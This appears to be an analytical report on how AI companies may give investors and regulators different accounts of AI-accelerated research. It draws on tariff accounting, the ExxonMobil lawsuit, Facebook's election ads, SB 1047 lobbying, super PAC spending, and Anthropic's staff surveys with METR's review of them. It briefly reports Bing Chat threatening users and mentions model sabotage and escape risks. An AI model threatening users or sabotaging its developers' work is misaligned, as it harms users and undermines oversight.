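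Progress can also have three possible levels instead of two. An AI company could then honestly show that its progress is not slow without revealing whether it is fast enough to trigger new duties. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three possibilities, private claims can sometimes be credible when no public claim is, whereas in the original model, a speaker with reason to be honest with each audience in private also has reason to be honest in public.

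Even in the original model, publicity can make a speaker less honest. Someone writing a reference may be more candid if its subject will never read it, and heads of state who negotiate in public may only posture. An AI company might likewise tell a regulator something in confidence that it would play down in front of investors, especially if the regulator could punish it for lying. So when a company's private and public statements differ, the private one may be more honest.

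The model also treats investors and regulators as independent, but investors care about regulation because it affects their profits. It assumes that the company knows the truth, though AI companies may misjudge how much AI is helping their researchers. And it assumes that regulators' belief in fast progress is bad for the company. A government that wants its country to lead in AI might reward the company instead.

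### Companies that ask for protection from imports

A company that wants a tariff on foreign competitors has to persuade officials that imports are hurting it. Officials judge this partly from the company's accounts, which its investors and lenders may also read. Jones (1991) studied a small number of American companies in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* and found evidence that they reported lower earnings while officials were investigating their requests.

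Earnings differ from cash because accountants have to make estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills. The resulting adjustments are called accruals. Jones's method predicts a company's normal accruals from its sales and equipment, and treats the rest as the managers' choice. If a company takes in $100 million in cash and its normal accruals are −$20 million, it should report earnings of about $80 million. If it reports $70 million, the method attributes the $10 million difference to the managers.

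That inference can be wrong, because a company losing customers to imports may have good reasons to expect more unpaid bills. A later study of the European Union, *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017), is more convincing because it compares companies that had more to gain from low earnings with companies that had less. It found that companies that accused foreign rivals of dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) also lowered their reported earnings around the start of an investigation.

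Welker described the preliminary findings in QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. In the years officials used as a baseline, the companies' earnings were about 1% of assets higher than their sales and cash flow could explain. In the years when imports were supposedly hurting them, earnings were about 1% of assets lower than expected. A company with a steady 8% return on assets would therefore have appeared to fall from 9% to 7%.

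The European Union calculates how far the foreign companies undercut local prices and how large a tariff would make up for the harm to local companies, then sets its tariff at the smaller figure. The unusual accounting was concentrated in cases where the harm figure would determine the tariff. Genuine business trouble would not explain that pattern, because it should affect companies' accounts whichever figure officials used.

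Companies that were raising money from shareholders or lenders lowered their reported earnings less, and Welker said that privately owned companies lowered theirs more than publicly traded ones. This is close to direct evidence for the two-audience model, since the companies seem to have weighed a better tariff against cheaper capital.

Officials review a tariff after five years to see whether it is helping the industry, so companies that want to keep it have a reason to look healthier. Welker reported that companies raised their earnings for these reviews. The companies evidently reported whatever suited the officials' question, rather than always making themselves look weak.

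Companies under investigation by competition authorities have a similar reason to look less profitable. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* reports that these companies' discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers choose, were lower during the investigations, while those of similar companies not under investigation stayed the same.

None of this shows that the companies broke accounting rules. Welker thinks no accounting standard could prevent the practice, because managers know the business best and somebody has to make the estimates. An AI company has even more freedom when it measures uplift, since no accounting standard defines the term. Welker suggests that trade officials look at indicators that do not come from the companies asking for help.

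### New York's case against ExxonMobil

In October 2018, New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil, alleging that it had misled investors about how it was preparing for climate regulation. The case was about the "proxy cost" of carbon that ExxonMobil said it used to account for future climate policies, not the projections that Exxon's scientists had made.

*People of the State of New York against Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2018), a complaint by the New York Attorney General, alleged that the company gave investors one estimate of the future cost of carbon emissions and used another in its own planning. ExxonMobil told investors that the cost in developed countries would reach $60 a ton in 2030 and $80 in 2040. Until June 2014, its internal guidance reached only $40 in 2030. The higher figure made the company look well prepared for strict climate rules, while the lower one made its oil projects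 look more profitable.

The emails quoted in the complaint look bad for ExxonMobil. In 2010, its greenhouse gas manager wrote that $60 was "likely more realistic" than $40. When he suggested matching the two figures in 2011, a colleague replied that Rex Tillerson, the chief executive, "has seemed happy with the difference previously". The company raised the internal figure in 2014. The state alleged that planners then warned of "massive GHG costs" at oil sands projects in Alberta, Canada, and that managers told them to assume existing rules would never tighten. This allegedly cut projected costs for 14 projects by more than $25 billion.

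ExxonMobil called New York's allegations "baseless" and blamed lobbying and political opportunism, according to Axios' *New York sues Exxon Mobil, saying it misled shareholders* (2018). Judge Ostrager dismissed the case in December 2019 after a twelve-day trial (*People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, 2019).

Ostrager found that the two figures measured different things. ExxonMobil used the proxy cost to estimate how all the world's climate policies would reduce demand for oil, and therefore its price. The lower figure was what the company might have to pay for a particular project's emissions. Alberta, for example, taxed only a share of emissions, so applying the proxy cost to all of them would have overstated the tax on a project there. By 2014 the company had disclosed that it used both kinds of cost, and before the first witness testified, the state's lawyers conceded that the two were separate.

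The state also had to show that a reasonable investor would have considered the difference important. It had said it would call investors who had been misled but called none. ExxonMobil's share price did not rise when the company published the two reports at the centre of the case. Rodger Reed, an analyst at Wells Fargo, read them about a year later and did not recall learning anything new. Near the end of the trial, the state withdrew two of its four claims, both for fraud under common law or equity.

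The ruling does not establish that everyone understood the numbers. Reed had written in one of his reports that ExxonMobil put a proxy cost of carbon on all its future developments, and he apparently thought this counted as a project expense, which was the misunderstanding the state had alleged. Ostrager thought this misunderstanding should not have affected Reed's overall view of the shares. In notes for a presentation in May 2014, an ExxonMobil manager had written that the company's reports "implied that we use" the public figure to evaluate investments. But no witness supported the state's theory that ExxonMobil had changed its guidance because the reports were unclear.

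The case suggests that an AI company that gave customers a high figure for uplift and regulators a low one might only be using two definitions of uplift. The difference is evidence of deception only if both figures are supposed to measure the same thing.

The case also suggests that investor-fraud law may do little about misleading forecasts. Ostrager held that no reasonable investor would base a decision on guesses about costs 20 or 30 years away. A court might be less forgiving of a misleading AI forecast, because AI companies often make claims about the next year or two.

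### What Facebook told advertisers

Facebook's website once had a section of political "success stories" for potential advertisers. The Intercept's *Facebook Quietly Hid Webpages Bragging of Ability to Influence Elections* (2018) describes some of them. Facebook claimed that its ads for Rick Scott, the Republican governor of Florida, had produced a 22% increase in Hispanic support. It described its work with the Scottish National Party as "triggering a landslide".

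In November 2016, a few days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg about complaints that Facebook had distorted what voters saw. Zuckerberg said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had "influenced the election in any way", according to the transcript published by Poynter (2016).

Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Giving People a Voice and Political Advertising on Facebook* points out that Zuckerberg was talking only about fake news, which he said was a very small part of what people saw on Facebook. A few false stories could have little effect even if ads aimed at carefully chosen voters had a large one, so The Intercept goes too far in treating his remark as a denial that Facebook could affect elections.

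Zuckerberg's explanation is harder to reconcile with the sales pages. He argued that voters "make decisions on their lived experiences", which would equally be a reason to doubt that Facebook's ads could change votes. Antonio Garcia Martinez, a former Facebook advertising executive, objected that the company had a "whole sales force in Washington DC" whose job was to convince advertisers that it could influence elections. Alphr's *Facebook removes boast that it helped the SNP win big in 2015* quotes his objection and reports that Zuckerberg later backtracked.

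Facebook may instead have exaggerated in its sales pages. Scott's support could have risen for many reasons besides his ads. Quartz's *Facebook says it can sway elections after all for a price* reports that Facebook also published success stories about Bernie Sanders and Gary Johnson, who both lost in 2016. Outsiders could see that the two messages were hard to reconcile, but they needed Facebook's data to work out which was wrong.

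By March 2018, Facebook had removed the politics section from its menu of success stories. A spokesperson said the company had archived some of the stories and that they were still available at their original links, but did not explain why the whole section had gone. Facebook's two audiences had been separate only because few people outside advertising had any reason to read these public pages, and that changed when journalists became interested.

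### Predictions for AI companies

If AI companies respond to similar incentives, they would probably play up evidence that attracts customers or investors without triggering new duties, such as high scores on coding benchmarks. They would probably play down evidence that triggers new duties but brings in no customers or investment, such as a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon.

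It is harder to predict how companies will treat evidence of acceleration, because it can both attract investors and alarm regulators. If a company reports that AI has doubled the pace of its research, investors may conclude that it is pulling ahead of its rivals, while regulators may conclude that a dangerous feedback loop has begun. Whether the company plays this evidence up or down probably depends on how much regulation would cost it. While laws are weak, it will probably tend to advertise the acceleration. As laws become stricter, it will probably become more cautious and could start casting doubt on the kind of evidence it once advertised, as tobacco companies did with evidence that smoking was harmful.

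The companies would probably also make different claims to audiences that don't overlap. Almost no one hears both a sales presentation and a private meeting with a legislator, so the claims made in them would likely differ a lot. The differences would likely be smaller in documents that both audiences read, including the filings for a share sale. This prediction will be the hardest for outsiders to test, because the private meetings matter most and leave the fewest public records.

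A better test is to compare one company's statements at different times. The import cases suggest that a company will sound more confident when it is raising money and more doubtful when officials are deciding whether to act. Comparing different companies is less reliable because they may honestly disagree about how fast AI is improving. The test works only if the evidence has not changed much between the statements.

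Companies may also let others cast doubt on the evidence. Godsell and colleagues found that companies lowered their earnings less when many of them had joined the same tariff complaint or when they were far apart. That suggests free-riding, because a tariff benefits every company in the industry, but a company that reports poor earnings looks worse to its own investors. An AI company that casts doubt on its own progress would also look worse to its investors, while its competitors would share the benefit. One would therefore expect individual companies to boast while their trade associations call the evidence uncertain. But only a few companies lead the field, so they could coordinate more easily than a large industry.

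A company would count against these predictions if it published a clear measure of acceleration that brought it new duties and no new customers, or if it gave investors and regulators the same figure with the same definition. Vague statements would be weak evidence either way. A difference between what a company told investors and what it told regulators would be stronger evidence for the predictions, but only if both statements described the same quantity at about the same time.

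The predictions also depend on companies wanting to avoid regulation. If a law would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, the company might benefit if both regulators and investors believed progress was fast. It would then have a reason to exaggerate progress to both.

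## Demands for more evidence and lobbying over AI laws

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors, and protect employees who reported dangers. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

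No AI model had caused harm on that scale, so much of the argument was about whether forecasts justified legislation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who wanted stronger evidence. Some were discussing SB 1047 and others AI rules in general.

| Who | What they wrote | Their stake |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California | There was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models | Politicians from the industry's home state |
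| Gavin Newsom, in his veto | The approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" | Governor of the same state |
| Martin Casado | Lawmakers should break new ground only "once we understand the marginal risks" | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies |
| Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors | Before "highly committal policy", risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" | Five had company ties that the article did not list |
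| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" | Princeton researchers; Casper and colleagues mention no company ties |

The companies with the most at stake lobbied in ordinary ways and mostly made other arguments. OpenAI said that the federal government should set such rules. Meta, which was giving away its Llama models for anyone to modify, objected that developers could be blamed for what other people did with their models. Anthropic asked for changes that limited what the state could do before any harm occurred. After getting some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

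The members of Congress come closer to failing the one-sided-proof test. They wanted evidence that the danger was real, but they also made a forecast of their own when they warned that the bill "could have unintended consequences" for American competitiveness. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on people who propose a new law, but doing so does not make one forecast better supported than the other.

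Casado's demand is easier to meet. He uses "marginal risk" to mean the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing computer systems. Researchers can measure some of this by giving one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets with a dangerous task. It is much harder to think of an experiment that would settle whether a future model will escape its developers' control.

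### How waiting for proof can prevent research

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, and that a government that waits for more before acting may never get it.

AI companies hold much of the evidence and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though one could have helped other researchers. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Anyone can notice a model insulting an ethnic group, but finding subtler prejudices in the words it associates with different people takes careful work. There is no data on a failure that has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights made engineers too confident.

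Companies also have a reason not to create the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email reporting a design fault may later implicate the company in court. Zuckerberg's email about Apple reflected the same incentive. If the law requires every developer to assess and document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant of them.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, and process rules, which govern how it does it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They concede that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process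 rules, including registering advanced models with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

SB 1047, which was vetoed, contained both substantive rules and process rules. The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was substantive, and critics could fairly ask how anyone would judge the danger. The safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections were mostly process rules, and the lack of evidence was a poor argument against them.

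The paper's weakest argument is that the burden of unnecessary paperwork is practically negligible compared with the long list of risks that AI poses to society. The fair comparison is with how much the paperwork would reduce those risks, which the paper does not estimate. Casper and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that companies may fear the information will lead to tougher laws later. They say this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to do.

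### The matched quotations

Casper and colleagues print three statements with the identifying words removed and ask readers to guess which industry each one defended, to show that demands for evidence can be a delaying tactic. One speaker wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Another accepted that the risks might justify precaution but thought "current evidence suggests otherwise". A third called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

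The first was a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the second was Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, and the third was Fred Singer writing about climate change in 1990.

The statements in the quiz are hard to tell apart, but the evidence available at the time of each was very different. The doctor testified after the Surgeon General's report, Singer wrote before the IPCC had found that people were affecting the climate, and in 2024 the worst AI harms were still entirely hypothetical. The same sentence was unreasonable in the first case and at least arguable in the last, so we cannot tell from the wording whether the speaker was manufacturing doubt or was honestly sceptical. Casper and colleagues also picked the quotations because they matched, though they warn readers not to jump to conclusions from quotes taken out of context.

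S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green knew how his company had used the demand, though "always" goes too far.

### The charge of undisclosed ties

Casper and colleagues direct their most specific accusation at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Five of the 17 had commercial affiliations that the article did not mention. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024, Bommasani and co-authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views, but the note did not name the companies.

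The article is more moderate than its critics suggest. It asks for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy, meaning laws that would do serious harm if they were wrong. It also calls for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, more research on risks, and a look at transparency requirements. Much of this overlaps with Casper and colleagues' 15 goals, although they complain that the article gives regulators no specific role. They also thank Bommasani for discussions.

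The private-knowledge test gives no grounds for a case against the article, because nobody has produced a document showing that its authors thought the risks were better established than they said publicly.

The article does worse on disclosure. A legislator who read an argument for caution about new AI laws would have wanted to know that one author was a Meta executive. But Casper and colleagues offer no evidence of hidden sponsorship, and their charge does not involve twelve of the article's authors. The audit of social media research also found that undisclosed ties are common. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which implies that they were hidden on purpose, but do not show this.

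The one-sided-proof test gives a mixed result. The article sets four milestones, including a list of the types of risk and research on how much AI adds to each. Casper and colleagues point out that it does not define what counts as reaching them, and that an existing database of AI risks arguably meets the first already. A standard without a clear endpoint can delay action as effectively as an impossible one. However, the last milestone is a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions in society. If people agreed in advance on what evidence would justify which law, it would be much harder for either side to change its demands later.

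A sincere demand for evidence should lead to some effort to gather it, and California did fairly well by this standard. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five authors whose ties Casper and colleagues had criticised, was one of the group's leaders, and Bommasani was one of its main writers. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the tobacco and energy industries as case studies of what happens when companies know more about their products' dangers than the public does. It recommended more transparency, outside assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It also accepted that forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons can count as evidence before harm occurs.

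People who had asked for more evidence ended up recommending much the same process rules as those who had accused them of delay, and California passed a transparency law later that year. The tobacco industry's research committee, by contrast, spent decades avoiding the studies that could have answered its question. The veto of SB 1047 still delayed legislation in California by a year, and the law that passed was narrower.

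### A study of 100 news articles

Casper and colleagues chose their examples to make a point, but Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to be more systematic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched 100 news articles for signs of capture, in which regulation comes to serve companies instead of the public, and found 249 instances.

The 27 mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and donations; conflicts of interest, such as officials who take industry jobs; pressure on other companies; evasion of the law; and influence over research and public debate. Two mechanisms in the last group, minimising risks and publishing speculative studies, resemble manufactured doubt, but the group also includes the opposite, hyping technologies.

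Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had collected during their own discussions. They found the other 75 through Google News, where searches around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act produced 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters stories, filtered the titles for words such as "antitrust" and the names of technology companies, checked the remaining titles by hand, and sampled from the 181 that were left.

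Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and shared none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. The 35 articles without any overlap suggest that the categories are quite open to interpretation, although exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options.

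Birhane and colleagues found arguments against regulation in 49 of the articles and sorted them into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), then national interest, then competitiveness (12). None of the 11 is a demand for better evidence of harm. The nearest is the rare argument that lawmakers should let the technology mature before they regulate it. In this sample, opponents of AI rules mostly argued about the drawbacks of regulation, which looks more like lobbying than a doubt campaign.

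The sample has limits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team collected themselves but only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the results depend heavily on where the articles came from. The search periods missed August and September 2024, when California was deciding whether to enact SB 1047. News stories also record what companies do in public and can miss what they plan in private. A reporter in the 1950s, for example, would have found little sign of what the tobacco industry's lawyers were planning. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure how often capture happens.

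### A divided industry

The cigarette companies agreed on a common position in 1953 and mostly kept to it, whereas AI companies publicly disagree with each other about AI laws and about whether the dangers are real.

Model developers have been the most willing to say that AI is dangerous. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the developers disagree about laws. Anthropic has funded campaigns for binding rules on the most advanced developers. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to a group that wants lighter regulation, though he gave his own money.

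Critics call this hypocrisy. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen attacked AI companies for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation. The accusation fits some companies better than others. It is also nearly the opposite of the charge against the tobacco industry, whose executives heard about the danger in private and denied it in public.

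Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in many young companies, which can least afford lawyers and auditors. These investors argue that regulation protects large incumbents and helps China, and they want one federal law to override state laws. Casado calls much of the debate about AI's added risks hypothetical. This is the closest the AI industry comes to the tobacco and fossil-fuel companies' demand for proof. The people making this argument profit if the law stays as it is, though they may also believe it.

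Meta's position on SB 1047 suited a company that gave its models away. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had also for years publicly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so there is no obvious gap between his private and public views. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, sells to nearly all AI developers and has lobbied hardest over limits on chip exports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI.

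These divisions make a joint campaign of doubt harder to run, because at least one large developer would probably contradict it. That developer could still have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's opponents suspect that it wants rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow, and a company that wanted such rules would gain by exaggerating the danger.

### Lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, hired 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, Andreessen Horowitz 42 and Nvidia 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was near the top of the list.

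The count includes every lobbyist whose filings mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, even if they worked mostly on other issues. Netflix and the American Hospital Association each hired about as many of these lobbyists as Nvidia did, and those two were presumably not trying to stop rules on catastrophic risk.

Lobbying spending is also hard to interpret. Companies paid outside lobbying firms almost $130 million for work that involved AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The figure excludes companies' own lobbying staff, but it can include fees for work on other subjects, because firms do not have to itemise them. Some clients wanted more restrictions on AI, including the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid more than $1 million and wants to stop AI companies from using music without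 permission.

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in what appears to be the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia spent $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier.

AI companies have an incentive to tell two audiences different things, which suggests that their trade associations would cast doubt on evidence of accelerating progress while the companies themselves boasted about it. Lobbying records cannot be used to test that prediction, because lobbyists must disclose their clients and the subjects they lobbied on, but not what they said.

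### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Donors have also built two large networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists donations to it of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network.

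Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's total gifts to such groups at more than $180 million and compares them to political spending by oil and drug companies. The comparison is partly fair, but it treats the money as one operation when the two biggest networks were working against each other. By Gage's figures, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation and $27.9 million from groups that wanted less. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the industry's political money, has a different count, with $37.6 million spent by the Leading the Future network alone.

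The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the pro-regulation side had hoped to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Fortune concluded that AI companies had got very little for their money in 35 elections.

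The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The same industry sent these opposite messages to different voters, and both appealed to party loyalty rather than addressing the evidence on AI.

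Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, looks more like the tobacco industry's front groups. It campaigns against stricter regulation and presents itself as a popular movement, but it does not have to name its donors. Transformer reports that it spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to build a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Its connection to Leading the Future is public, and NOTUS traced $5 million of its funding to that group, so readers can identify one sponsor but not necessarily the others. Philip Morris hid more when it helped create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition.

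Leading the Future's largest general-election bet in the November midterms was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Gage counts three competitive races that the network entered and lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina as competitive, but agrees that the network did badly. Its candidates won in safe seats, where they would probably have won without its support.

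The Democrats Public First supported won and most of its Republicans lost, but this had more to do with a national swing to the Democrats than with Public First's spending. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures on data centres. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will be able to propose AI laws in Congress.

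Technology shares fell after the election on fears that the new Congress would slow data-centre construction, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Hashim expects Congress to pass a law requiring testing early in 2027, though the president would still have to sign it. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition.

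## Anthropic's figures on how far AI speeds up its research

Even if Congress passes a testing law, regulators will depend on AI companies for much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's figures show how hard that evidence is to interpret. During 2026 the company reported that staff using its best model got about four times as much done, that its engineers merged eight times as much code as they once had, and that its research was not yet going twice as fast. These figures can all be true, but Anthropic drew different conclusions from them in different documents.

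### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 finding

When Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework had a capability threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A higher threshold covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out the lower threshold. A model that failed at tasks a junior researcher could do was clearly not ready to replace one. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that it had reached the threshold. Passing did not prove that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, because the tasks had clear goals and quick feedback. In one test, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached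 a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard software around it and a 427-fold speedup with experimental software.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether three months of work on the tools and software around Opus 4.6 would probably make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

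Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi wrote "Yikes" in response to Anthropic basing the decision on a staff survey.

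The same 16 people estimated their own uplift. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, meaning that they got between 1.3 and 8 times as much done. The median was 100%, or twice as much, and the mean was 152%. These estimates were lower than those in earlier surveys, which focused on the heaviest users of Claude. Anthropic chose a broader group because the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that lighter users may not know what the model can do.

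Anthropic was open about how weak its case was. It described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold. It also decided to publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was the main new duty the company would have had if the model had crossed the threshold. The finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it therefore spared the company little extra work, which makes it less likely that Anthropic distorted the evidence.

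### METR's review

Anthropic repeated the finding in a broader risk report that month. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR based its own judgment on its tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field. In February, Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from those months of use.

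METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies the wording of the answers as one of the main problems. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%, so sixteen such answers could not establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

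METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards low answers. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". And Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although some of the other eleven might also have misread the question or changed their minds in a conversation. METR rated this a minor problem and saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

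One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. Anthropic counted the reply as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Accurately reported, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. The missing answer hardly changes the evidence, but Anthropic reported a unanimous result it did not have. METR expected the company to correct this, and published a second version of its review without that objection.

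METR's broadest criticism was of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect because it could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly accelerate progress long before it could do that. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the research direction.

METR also distrusted the survey because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. The trials, including one published in July 2025 on experienced open-source developers, compare how long tasks take with and without AI, so researchers can check developers' impressions against measured times. Anthropic later cited METR's research as evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI raises their productivity. The 2025 trial tested much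 older AI tools, so it doesn't show how large the error is for Anthropic's staff today.

These biases may work in opposite directions, so we can't assume that Anthropic's staff estimates are all too high or all too low. Developers who overestimate their uplift make AI look more useful than it is, while a survey that nudges people towards "unlikely" makes it look less capable.

METR was not fully independent of Anthropic. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, for this pilot, veto publication. Michael Wagner described Meta's election research as "independence by permission", and the phrase fits this arrangement too. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic redacted nothing and allowed METR to publish a review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.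 METR wants to remove the general veto from future reviews.

### A fourfold uplift without a doubling of progress

By April, Anthropic had changed the threshold for automated research in a new version of its safety framework. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, concluded that the model met neither condition. Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

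When Anthropic surveyed staff again, one of the 18 thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic did not follow up with these people, but suspected that the numbers would fall if it did.

Before any follow-up, five of 16 people had given a worrying answer for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 for Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic described Mythos Preview, the newer model, as a striking leap. Either it is little better than Opus 4.6 as a substitute for a junior researcher, or the survey was too small to detect the difference.

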